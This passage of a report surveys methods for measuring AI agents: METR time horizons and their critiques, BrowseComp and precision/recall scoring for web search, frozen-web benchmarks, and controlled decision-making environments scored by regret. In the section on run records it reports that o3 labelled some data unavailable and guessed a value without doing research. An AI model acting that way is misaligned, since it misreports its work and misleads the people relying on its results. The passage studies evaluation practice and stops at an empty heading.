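Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at around 50 minutes in March 2025, and found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio implies β ≈ 0.86. An agent with these values would succeed in 80% of its attempts at ten-minute tasks, 50% at 50-minute tasks and about 12% at eight-hour tasks.

In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR's Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work for two hours without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. A task has to be one connected piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning,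 looking up prices from 200 chair suppliers would not be a long task, because 200 people could each look up one.

GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of passing each two-hour task. Human completion time leaves a lot of the difference in results between these tasks unexplained.

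### From March 2025 to November 2026

In the March 2025 paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
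|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The starting date matters a great deal, because the horizon grows about 7-fold in a year if it doubles every 131 days and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89. METR attributes the change in trend to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

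In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This error is small next to the intervals for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in March, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and when an agent passes most of them, there is little evidence of where its curve crosses 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in February. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

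METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that need judgement. The summary gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, which is close to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023 and shorter than the seven months in the first paper.

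A doubling time of about four months looks robust for METR's software tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in late November, accounting for uncertainty in the human times, which the original analysis treats as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the timed people as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift all models together, so it would hardly affect the trend. It could affect the trend if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which the published data can't rule out.

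### Does human time measure what is hard for a machine?

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating difficulty without using human times. It fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the passes and fails of many models on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties of the METR tasks with the logarithm of the human times. A straight line explained 81% of the variation (R²). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task that takes people ten times as long is about 2.8 units harder.

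Liu and colleagues next used the line in reverse, to predict human times from agents' results on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical prediction rose with each of the four time bands. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, the predictions were between half and twice the time the first team took for 92.3% of the puzzles. The correlation was much weaker than on the METR tasks (R² = 0.45), and the comparison left out puzzles that no model solved. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times by reading the tasks, they put the puzzles in roughly the right order but overestimated the times.

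The high figure for the METR tasks partly reflects their wide range of completion times. When one task takes three seconds and another takes eight hours, almost any sensible measure will rank them correctly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with an IRT model that lets difficulty follow a curve as human time grows. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the agents.

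Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line, mostly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the two nearly coincided, which makes it less likely that METR's horizons for strong models are badly wrong at high success rates. Moss (2026) argues otherwise in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He finds that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because its curve leaves out the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian's model also includes this variation, so a tenfold gap for the strongest systems is hard to explain.

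Outside software, human time is a less dependable guide. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons for tasks that involve clicking through websites and desktop programs are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR doubted that the time horizon was a suitable measure for questions about videos. Agents could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but task length had little to do with whether they succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of a broad range of workplace tasks, which also found that human time predicted success poorly.

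These results are a problem for using BRIDGE on new kinds of work. Liu and colleagues set the conversion from difficulty to time on METR's software tasks, then applied it to GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work. If an agent keeps failing to fill in a web form that a person completes in two minutes, the failures raise the estimated difficulty, and the conversion turns this into hours of supposed human time. Those hours still measure how difficult the task is for machines. For the supplier task, where the agent has to click through five websites, a builder would need to time some people doing it.

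Even within one domain, horizons depend on how the test was built. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve and a rival formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time, to results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both gave similar horizons and almost the same ranking of models. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they change with the people timed, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

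### Tidy tasks and strangers to the project

Many critics object that METR's tasks are unlike real work because a program can grade them, the instructions are complete, and the worker needs no knowledge of the organisation. METR largely agrees, and compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's context. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors coding tasks from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

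METR defends the trend more strongly than the absolute values. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks that take humans equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones, but their results improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. Later METR work found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

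The gap may be large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. But Naam had no METR measurements for these models and extrapolated the horizons from scores on another index, so the ratios include any error in that conversion. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which is a more serious challenge because METR defends its horizons by arguing that messy and tidy work improve at similar speeds.

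### What it costs to time people

The March 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, the two suites that supplied the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Replying to criticism in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author conceded that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

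Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. For the rest it relied on estimates, which are closer to expert labels than to measurements. This weakens the method at the task lengths the best agents now reach. Over the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no valid human time and use an expert's estimate instead.

Four attempts at each of 31 eight-hour tasks would take 992 hours. If each task took a 40-hour week, the same plan would need 4,960 hours, not counting replacements for failed attempts. That is nearly twice the work behind the whole 2025 paper. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the 4,960 hours would cost almost half a million dollars.

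Having few tasks also makes the results fragile. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks lay in the one-to-four-hour range that largely decided the 2025 estimates, so one or two extra passes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. A benchmark for search, decision-making and content creation would need a set of timed tasks for each, which would roughly triple the cost.

### Rating what a task demands

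A single human completion time also doesn't show why a task is hard. The supplier task could take an hour because the quotes are hard to find or because the memo is hard to write. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, so that several numbers describe each task. *Scales++* (2025), which uses these scales to choose smaller test sets, lists 16 of the dimensions, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, verbal expression and several fields of knowledge. GPT-4o, a language model, rates each task from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

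Unlike Rasch difficulties, these ratings don't depend on which agents have taken the test. Zhou and colleagues compare the ratings with results from 15 language models on 63 tasks to obtain an ability profile for each model. They also train a second program, an "assessor", to predict whether a given model will succeed on a task from the task's demand levels and a rating for how hard the answer is to guess. They report that the assessor predicts well on unseen questions, including questions from benchmarks it was not trained on.

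For the supplier task, forty irrelevant files in the folder should raise the level for identifying relevant information, and a second reader for the memo should raise the level for verbal expression. The list has no scale for decision-making. Choosing between C and D would fall under the scales for logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and critical thinking, so a builder who wants a score for decisions has to combine scales or write a new rubric.

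The method was developed for language models answering questions. For agents, the rater would also need to see the task's files and web pages, as in Ge and colleagues' coding study.

### Equal steps on the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, although people assume equal intervals when they call a new model a big leap. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra warmth anywhere on the thermometer, but no unit of capability always stands for the same amount of improvement. Every available measure is related to capability without being identical to it, so it may stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. On this view, the data can't settle whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

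Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example of such squeezing. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that analysts could plot the fitted abilities instead where human time tracks difficulty badly. After rescaling, these abilities nearly match METR's published horizons. But each step on the ability scale is a fixed change in the odds of success, and there is no reason to treat that as a fixed amount of capability either.

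METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is good evidence about how task length, measured in human working time, has grown. But it doesn't answer Lewis's point, because an hour of human work need not correspond to a constant amount of ability.

The choice of curve matters more for extrapolation. Moss found that four shapes of growth in ability fitted METR's data equally well but gave different forecasts. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 if ability rises in a straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if it follows a quadratic curve.

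## Tests with known answers: measuring search

Search is easier to grade than decisions or writing, because the answer can be short even when finding it takes many steps. An agent may need twenty steps to find supplier C's freight charge, but a program can immediately compare its answer with $2,600. *From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that research questions on the web, calls this "retrieval-verification asymmetry". A test writer can therefore make the search longer without making the grading harder.

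### BrowseComp: questions written backwards

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 1,266 questions with short answers. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a later search benchmark, the writers started from a fact they already knew and added clues until only that fact fitted. In an invented example, a writer might start from the name of a chair maker and ask which company was founded by two sisters in a port town, furnished a film set in the 1970s and changed its name after a fire. Each clue alone fits many companies, and a search engine has no simple way to combine the clues, but anyone who has the name can check them one by one.

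The question writer can confirm that the answer fits every clue, but can't search the whole web to confirm that no other answer does. If a second company fits, the grader will reject it even though it is correct.

The writers also screened the questions for difficulty. They tried up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer, and confirmed that the models of the time failed, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the same screen. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more clues.

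This screen sets a minimum difficulty but doesn't grade the questions above it. It also lowers the first scores, because the writers removed questions that the models of the day had answered. If an agent answers a question correctly half the time, one attempt still has an even chance of leaving it in the test, so an agent can fail every remaining question during the screen and do much better on a second try.

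People find BrowseComp's questions hard too. Steel.dev's *AI Agent Benchmark Registry* gives a human solve rate of 29.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found nearly the same rate, 30%, with a separate group of people who had to search for at least two hours before giving up. The same group solved 31% of the questions in LiveBrowseComp, a newer set of 335 questions meant to prevent models from relying on what they already know. Because people did about equally well on both sets, a model that does worse on the new one was probably using prior knowledge on the old one.

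Humans solve few such questions, and METR's time scale uses only successful attempts, so placing the questions on that scale takes many hours of human work. At a 30% solve rate, there are on average about 2.3 failures for each success, or nearly five hours of unsuccessful searching.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Agents have since overtaken the human searchers by a wide margin. The 2025 figures below come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, which dates them November 2025. The later ones come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*; a Steel.dev leaderboard; and a June 2026 table in R&D World (2026).

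| System | Date | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | November 2025 | 49.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | November 2025 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | June 2026 | 88.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | June 2026 | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | July 2026 | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
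| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, and OpenAI's comparison does not include Gemini 4.

Some of the differences come from the scaffold. When Anthropic ran several copies of Claude Mythos 5 together, the share of wrong answers fell from 12.0% to 6.7%. Long searches also produce more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to drop or condense some of it. Steel.dev lists the open-weight model Qwen3.5 at 78.6% with a scaffold that discards all the older text and at 69.0% with a simpler rule called context folding. That gap is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

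BrowseComp is now close to saturation. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 questions, about nine fewer than Claude Opus 5. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 0.7-point lead is too small to show which model searches better. Some of the 108 questions may also have faulty answer keys, and searching better would not help a model on those. Answers can leak to an agent during the test and raise its score.

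Smaller versions of BrowseComp save money but give less precise scores. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 120 of its questions, 60 for developing an agent and 60 for testing it. If an agent answers half of the 60 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on the full benchmark.

### Deep search and wide search

BrowseComp tests deep search, where the agent looks for one hidden fact. In wide search, the agent has to find a complete set, such as all the suppliers in a region that hold a certain certificate. An agent can often tell when a deep search is finished because the answer fits all the clues, but finding ten correct suppliers in a wide search doesn't show that the list is complete.

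Pass or fail is a crude way to grade a list. If an agent finds each of the 20 facts in the supplier table with 95% probability, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole table right only 36% of the time. Graders therefore use two measures:

- precision = correct items returned / all items returned
- recall = correct items returned / all items in the answer key

F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

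F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the supplier task, the purchasing manager could ask for every supplier with a current ISO 14001 certificate. The answer key is B, C, D and E.

| Agent's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| A, C, D | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| A, B, C, D, E | 80% | 100% | 89% |

The best score goes to an agent that may have checked nothing and copied all five suppliers. It scores well only because four of the five are correct. If it copied a directory of 100 suppliers that included the same four, its precision would be 4% and its F1 about 8%, though an ordinary average of precision and recall would still be 52%. A wide-search task therefore needs many plausible wrong candidates.

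Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) use all three measures in *Deep Research Bench*, a benchmark of 89 web research tasks of eight types. They work at FutureSearch, a company that does research for clients. They often use F1 when people can compile a complete list. Otherwise, they use recall and usually cap the number of items an agent may return. For instance, an agent might have to include a company's three most prominent projects in a list of at most 15.

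The answer key is the weak point of a wide-search test. Bosse and colleagues note that a person can spend hours or days compiling such a list and still not be sure it is complete. If the key omits a certified supplier that the agent found, the grader counts that supplier as an error, which lowers the agent's precision. This penalizes agents most when they search better than the person who wrote the key.

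### One pass rate, two scores

An agent that fails a search question may have missed the right page or misread it. Liu, Tan and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a study first published in March 2026. They wrote 296 questions of 15 types. GPT-5 first marked each answer pass or fail, and human experts reviewed all the marks. Grok Deep Research did best of the 16 systems tested, with an average of 19.9%. The systems ran on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are well behind the current leaders on BrowseComp.

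For each type of question, the researchers divided 100% between search and reasoning, according to where they judged the difficulty to lie. Here are four of the types:

| Task | Search weight | Reasoning weight |
|---|---|---|
| Find who published a quoted sentence, then count that person's GitHub contributions on one day | 90% | 10% |
| Work out a figure that no page states, from several reports | 50% | 50% |
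| Rank investment funds by growth, then calculate a statistic for the top ones | 20% | 80% |
| Explain the arguments of a report that does not exist (the agent should say so) | 10% | 90% |

A system's search score is the average of its 15 pass rates, weighted by the search weights. The reasoning score is the average of the same pass rates, weighted by the reasoning weights. The following scores apply this calculation to the study's published pass rates:

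| System | Search score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 7.9% | 12.9% |
| Grok Deep Research | 5.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3, reasoning only | 3.5% | 12.8% |

Perplexity ranks first on search and Grok third, but Grok ranks first on reasoning. The order changes because the systems pass different types of questions. Perplexity passed 24% of the quoted-sentence questions and Grok 4%, but Grok recognised 82.6% of the invented reports and Perplexity 47.8%. Liu, Tan and colleagues report a reasoning score of 21.6% for Grok, but their own pass rates give a lower score, which puts Grok less than half a point ahead of Perplexity.

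Each question was graded as a whole, so the search and reasoning scores don't measure the two abilities separately. An agent that finds the right GitHub page but miscounts the contributions fails the question, and 90% of that failure counts against its search score. Qwen3 has a search score even though the study ran it as a reasoning-only model. Four fifths of its reasoning score comes from questions about invented reports, and it rejected 95.7% of those reports. A model that always replied that it knew of no such report would do even better on those questions.

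The weights also show only how a task's difficulty is split between two causes, not how difficult the task is. A trivial task and an impossible one could both have weights of 50% and 50%. Every system failed every question of one type, in which some of the reports lack the figure the agent is told to extract. Those questions lower every system's scores without helping to distinguish the systems.

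A designer could test the weights by rerunning each question with the necessary pages supplied. If most failures then disappear, the difficulty was mainly in the search. Without such a test, the two scores are best read as a summary of which types of question a system passes. Each type has about 20 questions on average, so passing one more raises its pass rate by about five points.

### What justifies a weight?

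Other benchmarks combine several measures into one score. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Level-Navi Agent*, tested language models on 481 questions about the Chinese web, using the same scaffold for all of them. Their total score is out of 100:

total = 60 × correctness + 15 × similarity + 15 × relevance + 10 × e^(−searches)

An LLM judge rates correctness. Similarity measures how close the agent's answer is in meaning to the reference answer. For relevance, a language model predicts the question from the answer, and a program compares the prediction with the real question. The last term rewards agents that make few calls to the search component.

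Hu and colleagues justify the weights only by the importance of each measure, but a measure's influence on the ranking also depends on how much it varies between models. In nine runs with the InternLM2.5 and GLM-4 models, correctness ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, a difference of 19 points. Relevance stayed between 0.79 and 0.83, so it gave every run about 12 points and separated them by less than one. Similarity separated them by about two points and the search term by about one. Correctness therefore determines the ranking almost entirely, even though the other measures account for 40 points.

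The search term can also reward the wrong behaviour. An agent gets all ten points if it never searches, 3.7 if it searches once and 0.7 at 2.6 searches. One of the paper's main findings is that models are overconfident and often answer wrongly without searching. They normally lose far more than ten points for those wrong answers, but when two agents are equally often right, the one that relies on memory scores higher.

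The choice of weights needs a justification outside the formula. If each search costs money, a company can subtract that cost directly. If the total is meant to predict how useful people find the answers, a builder can fit the weights to people's ratings. If neither is possible, the builder can report whether the ranking changes under several sets of weights, or publish the measures separately.

### What the record of a run adds

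The number of searches is a process metric, which describes how an agent reached its answer. Other process metrics are the number of pages opened, the number of repeated queries and the evidence cited. The scaffold has to save this information during the run. Liu, Tan and colleagues built a scaffold that writes every query to a file with its time, the extracts returned and the links.

Search counts are hard to interpret because more searching can reflect either thoroughness or confusion. Bosse and colleagues found that agents that ran longer did not generally score higher. They also saw o3 label some data unavailable and guess a value without doing any research, which would look efficient if judged by search count alone.

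Bosse and colleagues then had o3 check individual steps from six models' runs for three kinds of error: inventing information in a tool call, repeating calls, and forgetting something the agent had already seen. Using a separate o3 call for each check on each step was more accurate than using one call for a whole run, but it cost more than running the agents. Forgetting best predicted a low score, but the three error rates together explained only about 9% of the variation in scores on the data used for fitting and 13% on new data. These rates may help a developer find faults in a scaffold, but they are a poor substitute for grading the answer.

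Evidence is more useful because a grader can require it as part of the answer. In Deep Research Bench, an agent asked for a number must also return a supporting extract and its web address, and the source must be at least as reliable as the reference source. This catches an agent that remembers the right number or copies it from a poor website. Under the same rule, each price in the supplier task would need a link to a current quote.

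Bosse and colleagues also ran each task with a single prompt and no tools, to see how much a model knows without searching. If a model answers a question correctly this way, the question provides little evidence about its ability to search. This control takes little enough compute for any search benchmark to include it, and it needs repeating with each new model.

### Freezing the web

Two agents tested six months apart on the live web face different search tests, even if the questions are the same, because pages disappear, new ones state the answer outright, and correct answers go out of date. Bosse and colleagues stored copies of a median of about 10,000 to 111,000 web pages per task, depending on the task type, and built a tool called RetroSearch that shows agents only those pages.

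When an agent makes a query, RetroSearch sends it to a live search service and removes any result it has no stored copy of. A small language model writes new extracts from the stored pages, and the agent receives the list in the format of ordinary search results. Because the search engine's ranking can change, the same query can return a different list next year even though the stored pages stay the same.

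Bosse and colleagues ran eleven model set-ups in both environments in spring 2025. The best average score was 0.51 on the live web, from o3, and 0.46 on the frozen pages, where o3 tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some of the grading is subjective or mistaken. These models are now several generations old, but the comparison between environments is still useful. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.92, so freezing the pages preserved the broad order but not the order of close competitors. Scores were 0.03 lower on average with frozen pages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking lost the most, falling from 0.48 to 0.39.

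Frozen pages also make the task less realistic, and can make it harder or easier. If the crawl missed a page with key information, every agent that needs it fails. If it missed misleading pages, the task becomes easier. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to avoid, since a designer can predict the path to the right answer but not the many paths to wrong ones. The stored web also lacks the broken sites and pages that block automated visitors, which agents face in real work. Stronger agents may look for pages that the crawl did not collect.

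Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial research products to the stored pages, so they tested the products on the live web. This meant leaving out the quarter of the tasks that depend on blocking a page that contains the answer.

Other researchers replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp questions, but *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) argues that its collection is small compared with what search agents normally face, and uses tens of millions of Wikipedia documents instead. A fixed collection with its own search engine keeps the pages and their ranking constant, so a builder can compare search methods fairly. But a Wikipedia collection has fewer of the advertisements, outdated price lists and contradictory sources that make it hard to find a supplier's real price.

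Even a collection that never changes gets easier over time, because newer models have learned more of its contents in training. Bosse and colleagues expect to collect new pages and rerun the whole benchmark periodically, which means paying to test the older models again to keep the scores comparable.

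## Controlled environments: measuring decision-making

A search test that runs on a frozen copy of the web stays stable, but its difficulty still depends on what the pages happen to contain. To test decision-making, a builder can instead write the whole environment, such as a shop, a timetable or a company that exists only as files and rules. The builder then knows every fact the agent has to discover, can change one feature at a time, and can compare the final state with the correct one.

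### Changing one setting at a time

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), first published in April 2026 as ACE-Bench, gives an agent a partly filled grid to complete, such as a timetable with five days and seven time slots. Each gap (a "hidden slot") has 25 candidate courses. Some candidates break a rule for that slot, such as a maximum price of 460. Others, called decoys, obey the slot's rules but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as a cap of 10,895 on the total price. Only one set of choices satisfies every rule.

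The supplier task would have decoys if the company bought chairs, desks and lamps from one budget. A desk supplier could meet every condition for desks and still leave too little money for the lamps.

The number of hidden slots sets the length of the task, and the total number of decoys sets how misleading the options are. The planned ranges were 1 to 17 slots and 0 to 10 decoys, but the experiments used up to 21 slots and 25 decoys. The agent can ask which candidates meet a condition, and it can make a limited number of checks that return only yes or no. All replies come from stored files, which saves time. Yang and colleagues found that the environment took up 34% of the evaluation time on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and 41% on τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer.

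The first tests varied either the number of slots or the number of decoys while holding the other fixed. With no decoys, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of slots. With 15 slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose. Thirteen open-weight models were then tested on 324 tasks, covering 54 combinations of the two settings in each of six subjects. The largest Qwen3.5 model did best with 84.9%, and smaller models in its family scored 74.7%, 36.1% and, at the bottom, 0.6%. The subject made little difference, with the 74.7% model scoring between 68.5% and 79.6% on each. In a further test on one model, randomly rejecting a tenth of the tool calls lowered scores at all settings.

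Each combination has only six tasks, one per subject, so a single extra pass raises a model's score on that combination by 17 points. Agents also fail longer tasks more often, even if no single choice is harder. An agent with an independent 98% chance of filling each slot correctly completes 98% of one-slot tasks and 65% of 21-slot tasks. Decoy counts are comparable only between tasks of the same length, because ten decoys mislead an agent less often per choice when they are spread over 20 slots than over five.

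### Rankings that change with difficulty

*Agentick* (Berseth, May 2026) is a benchmark of 37 small grid games, such as finding keys, pushing boxes and avoiding pursuers. A program generates each game at four difficulty levels, with 25 fixed random layouts per level, so every agent plays 3,700 games. Higher levels usually change several things at once. In the key puzzle, for example, the grid gets larger, there are more doors and the agent has to backtrack more. The levels are therefore ordered by difficulty but don't show which change made a game hard.

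These are the success rates of four agents:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on expert moves | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 |
| Mean | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.173 |

The reinforcement-learning agent, which learned the games by trial and error, beats GPT-5 mini on easy games but loses at the three harder levels, so the overall winner depends on the mix of levels the benchmark's builder chooses. With equal numbers of games at each level, GPT-5 mini leads by 31% to 29%. If half the games were easy and the rest were split equally among the other levels, the reinforcement-learning agent would lead by 39% to 37%.

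A Rasch model can't describe two agents whose scores cross as difficulty changes, because it predicts that the agent with the higher ability does better at every difficulty. A benchmark builder who finds such a crossing should publish the scores for each difficulty level.

The comparison is uneven because the reinforcement-learning agent is 148 separate agents, one for each game and level, and each practised for two million steps, while GPT-5 mini had no practice. Two million steps may have been enough for the easy games but too few for the others. Berseth did not test any flagship models.

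### Making the agent gather information first

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent gathers the facts it needs before it makes a decision. Its 323 tasks are set in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A language model with full access to the product's database writes each task. The request states a rule but leaves out the values that the rule produces. For example, a user asks the agent to add the unavailable songs in their favourites to a playlist, without naming the songs or saying how many there are. The agent has only the product's ordinary tools, so it must find the complete set before it changes anything.

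Zheng and colleagues label the tasks with six capability types. In a second version of the test, agents can also write code that calls the tools. The last column shows how many percentage points this added to the average success rate of 11 models:

| Capability | What the agent must do | Tasks | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data acquisition | Retrieve everything relevant before acting | 197 | 10.1 |
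| Multi-condition filtering | Find items that meet several conditions | 72 | 10.6 |
| Aggregation and computation | Count, rank or total what it retrieved | 159 | 9.5 |
| Cross-step dependency | Use earlier results in later steps | 207 | 8.7 |
| Precise boundary judgement | Apply exact limits, such as room capacity | 144 | 7.6 |
| Cross-entity cascade | Carry a change through to related records | 106 | 8.8 |

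Code helped most on mechanical work and least when the agent had to apply an exact limit. But the gains differ by only three points, and each task has 2.7 labels on average, so the capability scores are based on overlapping sets of tasks.

The grader compares the final database with the correct one and gives no partial credit. In the July 2026 results without code, Kimi-K3 led by passing 73.8% of attempts, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 72.0%. With code, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1% and took first place. Without code, models that made more tool calls tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.57), which suggests that many failures came from acting too early. The grader cannot confirm this for a single task, because a wrong final database doesn't show whether the agent missed a record or misapplied the rule.

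### Regret

Pass-or-fail scoring is often too coarse for decisions, since some wrong choices are worse than others. Regret is the value of the best available decision minus the value of the one the agent made. The optimality gap usually expresses this loss as a share of the best value. An agent that chooses supplier D when C is best has a regret of $200 and an optimality gap of 0.5%.

An agent that chooses supplier A, which has no certificate, spends $5,000 less than the best permitted choice. If the grader scored only cost, this agent would have negative regret and outscore an agent that made the best permitted choice. The grader therefore has to compute regret only among permitted choices and count violations separately.

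The 0.5% also needs a baseline, because D is the worst permitted choice. Berseth's score handles this by comparing the agent with both a random player and a strong reference program:

score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Choosing at random between C and D costs $37,100 on average, so D scores −1 on this scale and C scores 1. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), a random policy had an optimality gap of 57.6% on five-step problems and 46.4% on 15-step ones. A fine-tuned model's gaps were 3% and 15%, about a twentieth and a third of the random policy's.

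Regret can also show whether a missing fact matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents ask people for information that would change a decision. A solver compares two versions of a problem that differ in one hidden fact, and looks for the single plan with the smallest worst-case loss across both. Suppose the supplier task does not state whether delivery may take 30 days or 60. With a 60-day limit, B would be the cheapest permitted supplier at $34,800. C is permitted either way, but would cost $2,200 more than B if the limit were 60, so the agent should ask. The colour of the delivery van has zero regret, so the agent need not ask about it. The benchmark includes irrelevant facts so that a grader can tell whether an agent asks useful questions or just asks about everything.

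### Breaking rules on the way

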